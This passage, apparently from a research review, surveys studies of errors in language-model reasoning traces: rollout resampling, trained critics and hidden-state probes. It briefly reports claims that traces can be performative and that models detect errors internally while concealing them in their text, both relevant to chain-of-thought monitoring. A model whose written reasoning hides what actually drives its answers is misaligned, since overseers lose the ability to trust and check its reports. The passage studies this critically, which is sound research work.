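Another reply is that critics of traces study problems that don't require one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, makes this argument: on sufficiently hard tasks a model must use its trace as working memory, while on easier tasks the trace can be for show. (The talk says the case against faithfulness is sometimes overstated for this reason.)

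Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide evidence for both sides. They started with pretrained Qwen2.5 models, trained them with a final-answer reward, and made two measurements. For the first, they cut the trace short at each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer differed from the probability with the full trace. If the two probabilities barely differ, the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing the trace. For the second, they gave the trace, with the answer removed, to another model and tested whether that model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

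For the 3-billion-parameter model, the answer's dependence on the trace fell in 19 of 40 tasks, and the second measure fell in 17. Both rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. So final-answer rewards can produce traces that don't help the model answer, but mainly on tasks that it can learn without traces.

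### A theorem and a counterexample

The most direct challenge to the maze result comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that a final-answer reward favours correct reasoning without ever inspecting it. Let α be the chance that a correct trace ends in a correct answer, β the same chance for an incorrect trace, p the share of traces that are correct, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are:

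correct traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect traces: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive advantage on average and incorrect ones have a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct traces steadily more common. They acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model's biases happen to lead to right answers.

The condition appears to have held in the random-wall maze model. The published figures imply that before reinforcement learning, about 97% of its valid traces ended in a correct path, compared with about 10% of its invalid ones. Yet the share of all responses with a valid trace fell from 39.7% to 32.8% after training. The argument probably fails at its last step, which infers that a class of traces with a positive average advantage will become more common. That would follow if training could adjust each trace separately,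 but all the traces depend on the same parameters, so rewarding successful invalid traces can lead the model to make more errors in all its traces.

Wen and colleagues also tested a much larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, before and after reinforcement learning. They counted an attempt at an AIME problem as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On this measure the trained model stayed ahead even when each model had 1,024 attempts, although the original model caught up when only answers counted. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily. But on easy problems, a substantial share of the model's responses still had flawed reasoning, even though nearly all its answers were right.

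In these experiments, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace repeatedly, and some hard cases were checked by hand. Judges of that size miss many errors, and they may miss more in the polished traces of a trained model. The result is therefore weaker than a formal check, but it concerns the kind of trace people read. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) also used model judges. It found that reinforcement learning made the steps of grade-school solutions more consistent with each other, but it warns against mistaking this consistency for correctness.

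*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a final-answer reward predicted 85.6% of programs' outputs correctly but only 63.5% of their intermediate values, which an interpreter can check. Correct steps can still matter to performance, since *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 5% to 6% on logic problems from training on verified steps as well as answers.

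*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It treats the tokens as stored state that carries a computation from one token to the next, and argues that their role in the computation need not match their meaning in English. This fits the scrambled arithmetic traces, which kept the names and values but put them in an unreadable order, and still helped the model.

### How much a false step explains

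In the arithmetic study, an invalid trace was a good reason to doubt the answer. At 23 operations, the answer was correct after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. For the swapped maze models, trace validity could not show whether a path was right, because all their traces were invalid.

Even when a false step predicts a wrong answer, it is weak evidence of what caused that answer. The step may have had no effect, or the model may have reached its answer by a computation that the text doesn't describe. To show that a step affected the answer, an investigator has to change the step and see whether the answer changes.

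In one of the iGSM traces, a false step fed into every later line without changing the answer. The model had to find the number of cheetah runs in a national park. It calculated the number of animals in another park as 15, when the correct value was 6. The problem defined the number of zebra paddocks as 5 more than the number of animals, and the number of cheetah runs as 9 times the difference between those two numbers. That difference is always 5, so correcting the 15 to 6 would leave the answer at 22.

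## Experiments that resample the reasoning from each step

Replacing the 15 in the cheetah problem with a 6 is easy because the problem generator supplies the right value. In free-form prose, an investigator would have to write the replacement sentence. Resampling has the model write the alternatives instead. The investigator then compares how often rollouts reach a particular answer when they start just before a step and when they start just after it.

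### How precise the estimates are

If 30 of 50 rollouts from some point end in the right answer, the estimated continuation value there is 0.6. Another 50 rollouts might give 0.52 or 0.66. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(V(1 − V) / N)

Here V is the true value and N is the number of rollouts. For V = 0.5 and N = 50, the standard error is about 0.07. A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.10. A step with no effect will therefore seem to change the value by more than 0.1 about a third of the time. If the value stayed at 0.5 for 300 steps, about 100 of them would appear to matter.

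In the pens trace, 50 rollouts per step would easily reveal the drop of 0.52 at step 3, but not the drop of 0.05 at step 1. Du and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a change must be about 0.28 to be detected 80% of the time with 50 rollouts on each side. Detecting a change of 0.1 that reliably would take about 392 rollouts on each side.

Resampling a 300-step trace 50 times from each step takes 15,000 rollouts. A rollout generates only the rest of the trace, which is half of it on average, so the total is roughly 7,500 times the text of the original. With thinking mode on, the model that Du and colleagues studied wrote hundreds of steps per trace and sometimes more than a thousand. They dropped traces of more than 600 steps, which left 81% of the traces. Because resampling takes so much compute, most of these experiments use small models and problems whose answers a program can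 check.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, collected 100 rollouts per sentence from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

They measured a sentence's importance by how much it changed the whole distribution of final answers, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

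D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they diverge. Bogdan and colleagues applied it in three ways:

- **Forced-answer importance** compares the answers that the model gives when it has to stop and answer immediately, before and after the sentence.
- **Resampling importance** compares the answers from full rollouts that start before the sentence with those from rollouts that start after it.
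- **Counterfactual importance** is the same, except that it discards rollouts from before the sentence if their first new sentence means much the same as the original.

The choice of measure changes which sentences rank as important. Calculations ranked highest under forced answering. On counterfactual importance, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, ranked above calculations and recalled facts. A calculation can supply the number needed for a forced answer even when an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable. If the model resamples from just before the calculation, it usually does the same calculation again. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs showed a similar pattern.

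In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed that five base-16 digits make 5 × 4 = 20 binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer early did not reveal this turning point, because the model had not yet done the conversion. It did not work out why 20 was wrong until sentence 66.

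The KL divergence has a drawback for finding errors, because it doesn't show whether a sentence made the right answer more or less likely. Suppose two answers, one of them right, are equally likely before a sentence. The divergence is 0.22 whether the sentence raises the chance of the right answer to 80% or lowers it to 20%. Du and colleagues prefer advantage partly because its sign shows whether a step moves the model towards or away from the target answer.

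Even a signed measure would not separate errors from other influential sentences. Another problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for pages 1 to 488. There are 188 fours and 98 eights, so the answer is 90. In a wrong trace, the model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and got 89. Stating the 89 raised the chance of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, and the remark raised the chance of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. In one of those checks, the model went back to the hundreds place, where its count was already right. Bogdan and colleagues found that this late check raised the chance of the trace's final answer by 0.41, making it one of the more influential sentences in the trace even though the mistake was in the units place.

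Twenty traces are a small sample, and GPT-4o assigned the sentences to categories. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing at a given point, because only a handful of rollouts are left to compare. Bogdan and colleagues treat their results as preliminary and did not formally study how models correct errors.

### Separating real changes from noise

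Du and colleagues ran a larger experiment, using 30 problems from each of six mathematics tests. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each problem ten times with thinking mode off. The smallest model also answered problems from three of the tests with thinking mode on. Du and colleagues treated each block of text between blank lines as a step and ran 50 rollouts for each. Unless otherwise stated, their results are for self-advantage, which takes the trace's own answer as the target.

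To overcome the sampling noise, they assumed that the value stays level for a stretch of steps, jumps, and stays level again. A changepoint algorithm looks for the jumps. If the value is level for 25 steps, the algorithm can pool 1,250 rollouts and detect a change that 50 would miss. Du and colleagues then called a step consequential if two conditions held:

- There was at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeded 0.1.
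- The data pinned the jump to that one step.

The algorithm found 17,310 jumps, of which 7,563 met both conditions.

These labels are much more reliable than step-by-step comparisons. When Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half, 97–99% of the consequential steps found in one half replicated in the other. Flags from an ordinary test on each step replicated 10–36% of the time. The method still misses many moderate effects. In simulations, it found about half of the jumps of 0.15, three-quarters of those of 0.2 and nearly all of those of 0.3. It also handles gradual change badly. When the simulated value rose evenly over five steps, the method usually flagged one of them.

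About 2% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on, or one or two steps in a trace of 300. In traces that reached the right answer, steps that expressed uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential in both modes, as in the results of Bogdan and colleagues. But in thinking mode, calculations were also among the most likely, which doesn't fit the idea that calculations merely follow from plans. In traces that reached a wrong answer, steps that stated the final answer were the most likely to be consequential.

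A low rate of consequential steps makes sense if the model had a good chance of answering correctly before it began. In 61% of the small model's traces with thinking mode on, the chance of a correct answer stayed clearly above one half from the first step to the last, compared with 24% with thinking mode off.

Du and colleagues checked whether any single step in wrong-answer traces accounted for at least half of the rise in the probability of the wrong answer. They found such a step in 48–56% of these traces with thinking mode off, but in only 24% with it on. With thinking mode on, the probability rose gradually in 59% of the traces. The result comes from one small model, but if this holds more widely, many wrong answers in long traces can't be attributed to a single step.

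Sometimes the cause of a wrong answer is in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave the small model, in thinking mode, 100 stories and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Readers had overwhelmingly judged that the author was. Adding a sentence saying that an expert disagreed with that verdict raised the share of responses siding with the author from 37% to 95%. It also lowered the share with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most of the traces with the added sentence, no single step produced the answer, because that sentence had largely determined it before the reasoning began.

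Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used the models' internal states to identify steps written after the model's answer appeared to be fixed. Replacing the text of those steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A false statement in such a step would be an error in the text, but it probably would not explain the answer.

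### Whether the text shows which steps matter

Du and colleagues next tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps without rollouts. They showed Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters the question, the answer, the full response and one step, and asked how much that step had changed the probability of the answer. They also trained critics from the same models, using the rollout results for other problems.

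Du and colleagues had each judge rank the steps by importance, then scored the ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. This score is the judge's precision, the share of its selected steps that are truly consequential, averaged as the selection grows from the top of the ranking until it includes every consequential step. A random ranking scores about 0.02 when 2% of steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from noisy rollouts. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers ranked the steps using half of the rollouts and scored that ranking against labels from the other half.

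The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the small model's traces with thinking mode off, which is better than chance but about one-ninth of the ceiling. On a mathematics test that was not in the training data, its score was about one-sixth of the ceiling. The trained critics did much better, but mainly on traces with wrong answers. The table shows their results on held-out traces with thinking mode off.

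| | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision among the top-ranked 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Ceiling for that precision | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

In wrong-answer traces, a critic's few most confident choices were about as accurate as the rollouts allowed. This could help someone decide where to look first, but it may not be very impressive, because the consequential steps in these traces are often the ones that state the final answer, and a critic can spot those without understanding the reasoning. In right-answer traces, the critics rarely found the consequential steps, and larger critics did barely better.

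In thinking mode, the trained critics scored 0.037–0.066, well above chance but far below the ceiling of about 0.3. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because a smaller share of steps, about 0.5%, was consequential. The often-quoted ninefold gap comes from ordinary step-by-step answers, not from the long traces of a reasoning model.

An untrained 27-billion-parameter judge is also much weaker than the best available models. Stronger untrained judges scored higher when asked directly about importance, so a frontier model might do considerably better. Du and colleagues suggest that the text of right-answer traces may contain little information about importance. The weak gains from larger critics support this suggestion, but all the critics learned from a fairly small set of mathematics problems.

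More fundamentally, these judges had to find consequential steps, not mistakes. In a trace that reaches the right answer, a consequential step may be the insight that solved the problem, and a false statement is not consequential if the model would have corrected it anyway. A critic could therefore find every false step and still do badly on this test. Advantage measured towards the correct answer, which is strongly negative for a damaging step, is a closer match to error-finding. On that measure, the trained critics scored only 0.028–0.092, with a ceiling of 0.60, and every untrained judge except Qwen3.6-27B was at chance.

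### Wrong commitments early in a trace

Other researchers start from a mistake that a reader has identified and use rollouts to test how much it matters. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a trap as the earliest wrong commitment that severely restricts the later reasoning, such as an unjustified assumption but not a small arithmetic slip. They found traps in 89% of 484 wrong traces from four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The rate fell from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest.

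A language model, GLM-4.7, located the traps with access to the correct answer. It was instructed to identify exactly one trap, though it could return none. Both choices would tend to raise the count. Two people checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 93%, but checking a proposed location is easier than finding it independently. The 89% therefore shows that a model can usually point to a plausible early mistake in a trace already known to be wrong.

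The resampling experiment provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict where the trap was, then restarted wrong traces from three kinds of position. The table shows how often the new continuations reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut at the predicted trap | Cut at a later attempt to check or repair | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
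| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the suspected mistake helped more than leaving it in and letting the model try again to repair it. In one geometry problem, the model assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. When restarted from just before that assumption, it worked out the actual shape and got the right answer.

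The position of the cut is a confounder, however. A cut at the trap comes before any attempt to repair it, so the model rewrites more of the trace. Traps also tend to come early, with 44% in the first fifth of the trace. Some of the benefit may therefore come from restarting earlier, not from locating the trap. Chen and colleagues partly tested this by comparing their full restart method with cuts at fixed positions. Across four tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.4% with their method and 54.1% with the best fixed position. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9% and 73.1%. Their method also varied how strongly it disturbed the new attempt, so the gain from knowing the location may be smaller than these differences. Even after the best cuts in the table, more than four-fifths of the continuations failed, which suggests that many of these problems were too hard for the model.

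Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied only the first step, which they defined as everything before the model first writes "Alternatively". First steps averaged 1,355 tokens in the benchmark they later built. They made the model answer immediately after the first step and called the step incorrect if that answer was wrong. Final accuracy was 40% lower after an incorrect first step than after a correct one.

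That comparison doesn't show that a false statement caused the gap. A first step can be true and still stop before giving the answer. It may also be a sign that the problem is hard for the model, although the gap persisted when Liao and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty.

The researchers came closer to a causal test by taking the model's own correct write-up, removing the sentences that announced the answer, and using the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they added or subtracted 1 or 10 wherever the answer still appeared. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct version and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. A single wrong number in an otherwise sound argument can therefore mislead these models, although this error is especially persuasive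 because it comes at the end of a polished solution.

The effect was much smaller with mistakes a model had made naturally. Liao and colleagues collected 53 competition questions, each with a flawed first step by the 7-billion-parameter model, and had eight open models continue from that step. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points compared with starting fresh, or about two to six questions. Qwen3-235B, the largest, lost nothing. The questions were so hard that even Qwen3-235B solved only 47.2% of them, so the models had less accuracy to lose.

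### Failed attempts as statistics

Locating the mistake may not be necessary for repairing a failed attempt. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried to predict which intervention would help from the probabilities of the tokens in failed traces, without using what the text means. They compared small fine-tuned models with their ancestors, the pretrained models from which they came. The comparison produced three statistics:

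- The first measures how much of the trace shows an unusually strong preference for the chosen token compared with the ancestor.
- The second measures how sharply that preference peaks at one point.
- The third measures how easily a change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, would shift the probabilities at the peak.

The rule chose an intervention based on which statistic was highest. If it was the first, the rule mixed in the ancestor's predictions throughout the trace; if the second, it mixed them in at one point; if the third, it raised the temperature at one point. The alternative was to retry. On a "Steerable-Hard" subset containing 37% of the failed problems, the rule raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. Over all the failed problems, it was no better than retrying, because it did worse on the other 63%.

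The gain on the subset is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection of problems favors any rule that avoids retrying. A problem was included only if retrying usually failed and some other intervention beat retrying by at least 5 percentage points. A user can't tell which failures qualify without first trying the interventions. Islah and colleagues also found that they could not predict the best intervention for a given problem better than a simple baseline.

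The statistics also do not reliably locate the mistake. Intervening at the point where the fine-tuned model differed most from its ancestor was not consistently better than intervening at a random point. For the Qwen3 models, the random point was better by 6.9 percentage points on the selected problems, while for a model distilled from R1, the point of greatest difference was better by 11.4 percentage points.

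The paper's subtitle, "But Not by Reading Them", goes further than its evidence. Islah and colleagues compared one of their interventions, the ancestor's help, with having the model explain its failed attempt in words and then revise it. On code problems, the 4-billion-parameter model recovered from 57.1% of its failures with the ancestor's help and from 22.4% by explaining them. On grade-school mathematics, however, the smallest model recovered from 82.1% with the ancestor's help and from 91.8% by explaining them. So the statistics contain some useful information, but these results do not show that the text is useless for choosing a repair.

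### What continuation values miss

A step that is essential to an argument can have an advantage of zero, just as a habitual error can. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. A different result for one part of the expression might make the answer wrong, but the model never writes a different result.

The algebra shows how large this effect can be. Let π be the probability that the model writes a particular step next. Du and colleagues prove that the difference between writing that step and writing something else is

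A / (1 − π)

where A is the ordinary advantage. Suppose a model writes the right step 90% of the time and then succeeds 95% of the time, but succeeds only 5% of the time otherwise. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the step's advantage is only 0.09. Its effect compared with the alternatives is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.90. In principle this correction would reveal the step's importance, but only about 5 of 50 rollouts would take the other path. The investigator would also have to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same, and for that reason Du and colleagues did not test the corrected measure.

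A rollout also counts as a success if its final answer is right, even when its reasoning is wrong. In the pens example, a rollout might divide 96 by 9, get 10 with a remainder of 6, and then subtract a bag "for the broken pens". It would reach the right answer of 9 bags through invalid reasoning and raise the value of the faulty step before it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing alone could keep the value near 0.25 after a fatal mistake, well above the cut-off of 0.1 that defines a recovery-loss step. Liao and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their benchmark because models could guess the answers. Checking the reasoning in every rollout would solve the problem, but it would require a reliable step-checker, which investigators are trying to do without.

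Xie and colleagues' objection that rollout values depend on the model also applies here, since the flawed first steps made most models miss several questions but did not make Qwen3-235B miss any. Du and colleagues make the same point about Math-Shepherd, which labelled training steps using eight rollouts from a different model than the one that wrote the steps. The labels may therefore describe the abilities of the model that produced the rollouts better than those of the model that wrote the steps. With eight rollouts, the estimate also has a standard error of about 0.18 when the true value is 0.5.

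The investigator therefore needs to be able to restart the original model partway through its own reasoning. Liao and colleagues could do this only with models they ran themselves. The interfaces to closed models generally accepted the flawed first step only as part of the user's message, where the model might treat it as something the user had written.

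## What a model's internal states reveal about its errors

Resampling is slow because the model has to write thousands of new continuations. Examining the model's internal computation on the original trace takes much less computing. For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. If these numbers differ between sound and faulty reasoning, a small classifier could detect the difference in a single pass over the trace. Like resampling, this method requires access to the model itself, not just its text.

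### How a probe is trained

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained their probes in four steps:

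1. The model solves 100 mathematics problems and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each trace, at several layers.
3. They label the trace 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
4. They fit w and b separately for each layer and keep the layer that predicts best on problems left out of the fitting.

The labels don't indicate where a trace went wrong, so a probe can score well on them by picking up signs that the problem is hard or that the answer is a guess, without responding to the faulty step. A high score is therefore evidence that the probe can detect that a trace contains an error, but not that it can locate the error.

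An investigator could still run the probe at every step and look for a sudden change. Subhnil and colleagues proved that if every step in training carries the label of the trace's final answer, the ideal prediction after step t is the continuation value V_t, provided that the hidden states preserve everything relevant in the text so far. On the pens trace, an ideal probe's prediction would therefore change sharply when the model leaves out the broken pens and barely change at the false multiplication.

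Even a perfect probe could not always identify the recovery-loss step as the model writes it, because whether a step qualifies depends partly on text that does not exist yet.

### Predicting wrong answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether the intermediate answers in its reasoning were correct. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had a Gemini model judge the answer in each piece, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece. AUROCs were mostly above 0.7, and exceeded 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Stopping the model once the probe gave an intermediate answer a high probability of being correct reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

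This comes closer to locating the error, because it shows which intermediate answer is probably wrong, though not which earlier step caused the mistake. The probes' performance also depended on the type of problem. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic questions.

Yuan and colleagues report a higher figure, an AUROC of 0.95 for their Qwen2.5-3B probe on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.67, averaging 4.55 out of 5 when the model was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. But the probes for the other four models tested on new problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

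Yuan and colleagues argue that models detect their errors internally and conceal them in the text. Their main evidence is a classifier that used only the words of the first reasoning step and had an AUROC of 0.59. A probe on the hidden state at the same step scored 0.787, about 0.20 higher. The hidden state at the end of the whole trace gave 0.95, but comparing that with 0.59 would be misleading because the classifier used only the first step.

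That gap may be partly due to the difficulty of the problem. The model has processed the question by the first step, so its hidden state can carry information about the question, while the text classifier was given only the words of the step. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts had higher error scores by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three of four ordinary models, but by only 0.13 in the fourth. So in at least some models, the probes respond to something about the attempt, not just the difficulty of the problem.

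The control did not work for the one reasoning model tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.852, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. On these, the wrong attempts scored slightly lower, which could easily be chance. The AUROC could therefore mostly reflect which problems were hard. Yuan and colleagues describe this model as trained by reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the distilled models learned by imitating R1's text.

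### Trying to correct the errors

If a hidden state contains a signal of an error, changing that signal might correct the error. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using it:

- **Steering** removes the probe's error direction from the hidden states as the model writes. It raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- **Selection** samples several attempts and keeps the one with the lowest error score. With 12 attempts per problem, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
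- **Self-correction** asks the model to revise its answer. Always revising lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the answers that really were wrong raised it by 1 point at most.
- **Patching** puts hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one. With an equal blend of the two, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The selection result supports a different criticism, that much of the probe's AUROC of 0.95 probably comes from differences between problems. If the probe could tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem that well, it should have chosen much better among 12 of them.

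The patching result is weak evidence about whether the error signal had a causal effect, because the blended states made the model's output incoherent. One version of the intervention, which subtracted the error direction, did raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 15 problems.

Other interventions on internal states have had more success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single hidden states from a reasoning trace into a run where the model answered directly. On average, this recovered the answer for 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that some layers of reasoning models barely used earlier steps. They raised accuracy by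 adjusting how information passes between steps. These results show that internal states can affect the answer, but neither study identified a particular wrong step and repaired it.

### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors themselves to reduce the influence of problem difficulty. They generated arithmetic problems with two to four linked calculations and gave each model two versions of the partial working for each problem, one with a correct first result and one with a wrong one. The wrong result might be one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Since both versions belonged to the same problem, a probe could not separate them by difficulty.

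For all five models, including Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on, the probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. Leaving all versions of a problem out of training changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. A probe trained without one of the five types of error still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91.

The same probe could not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. Goel and colleagues tested whether it could separate traces in which the error had made an otherwise correct answer wrong from the other traces with an error. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.53, which is about chance.

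The hidden states may still contain that information. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to recognize errors, then used its score to predict their consequences. If nearly every corrupted trace scores close to the maximum, the score can't rank those traces by consequence. A probe trained on consequences might do better. There were also few useful cases, because a planted error can only change a right answer to a wrong one if the model would otherwise have been right, and the ordinary models solved only 23–31% of the problems when no error was planted.

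The result still matters for auditing, but most of the errors that Lee and colleagues found in long traces had no link to the final answer, so a perfect error detector would mostly flag steps that the answer did not depend on. Anyone who checked the arithmetic could also have found the planted errors. The main comparison always placed the error in the first result, so it did not test whether the probe could locate an error. Goel and colleagues leave that to future work.

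Goel and colleagues tested whether the probe could trigger a repair. In one method, the model recalculated the earlier result whenever the probe detected an error. The share of traces the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. They consider this evidence that the signal is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers, and they claim only that a probe can decode it. Their best method sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong.

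### Locating the step at which recovery was lost

Subhnil and colleagues tested detection and localization on the same models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. They collected 144,000 traces from each model and trained a probe that reads two layers at every step. The probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The researchers had decided in advance that a gain of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states, and both gains were smaller than that. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved predictions slightly, so the two do not contain exactly the same information.

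They then checked which wrong traces the probe missed, meaning those it gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Little chance of success from the start (capability gap) | 72% | 80% |
| One step made the trace unrecoverable | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable at the end (near miss) | 49% | 47% |

The high rates depend partly on the 50% cut-off. About 83% of the larger model's traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely give a trace less than a 50% chance of being right. A stricter cut-off would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. But the cut-off does not explain why the probe was more confident in traces ruined by a single step than in near misses. For the larger model, the probe scored a randomly chosen ruined trace higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time.

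A second probe, trained partly on rollout results, read the same hidden states but reversed that order, scoring the ruined trace higher only 40% of the time. The way researchers train a probe affects its scores, so neither ordering necessarily shows how the model itself represents its errors.

To test localization, Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to name the recovery-loss step from the hidden states of a completed trace. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

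predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The constant f is the same for every trace, and the researchers chose it using other problems. If f is 0.75 and a trace has 21 steps, the rule predicts step 15, whatever the trace contains. The rule is a strong baseline because the point where the model can no longer recover typically comes late, 70–75% of the way through the trace.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled one, so even a correct prediction narrows the search only to five long steps. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, the probe averaged 46.3% and the length rule scored 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe that estimates continuation values. It scored 42.9%, and the rule scored 50.3%.

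There are two reasons for caution about this negative result:

- **Noisy labels.** The researchers used only 4 to 16 rollouts at each point they tested, and they tested roughly every second step. When two sets of rollouts covered the same 815 traces, they disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of them. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe could score against such labels.
- **Shifted token positions.** A processing error meant that the probe read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

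Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more. Their average of five probes for the smaller model beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about the error's location beyond length. Individual probes were also not simply copying the rule, since they disagreed with it on about a third of the traces, with the probe and the rule right about equally often.

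A search using rollouts tested an average of 6.6 points per trace and came within two steps of the labelled step 80.4% of the time. This score is much higher than the probe's, but the two are not comparable because the search used the same rollout estimates that had produced the labels.

Hidden states may make the first false step easier to find. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) treat a trace as a path through the space of hidden states and look for an abrupt departure from the path that correct steps follow. One version of their detector worked across models and datasets, but it needs labels for the correct steps to define the normal path. The version without labels beat other methods based on internal states on familiar data, but performed far worse on new models and datasets.

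### Why the text baselines differ so much

The text classifier did much worse in Yuan and colleagues' study than in Subhnil and colleagues'. The weaker the text classifier, the more a probe seems to detect that a reader could not.

| Study | What the baseline used | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Words of the first step | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 4B | Eleven features of the whole trace | 0.78 | 0.81 |
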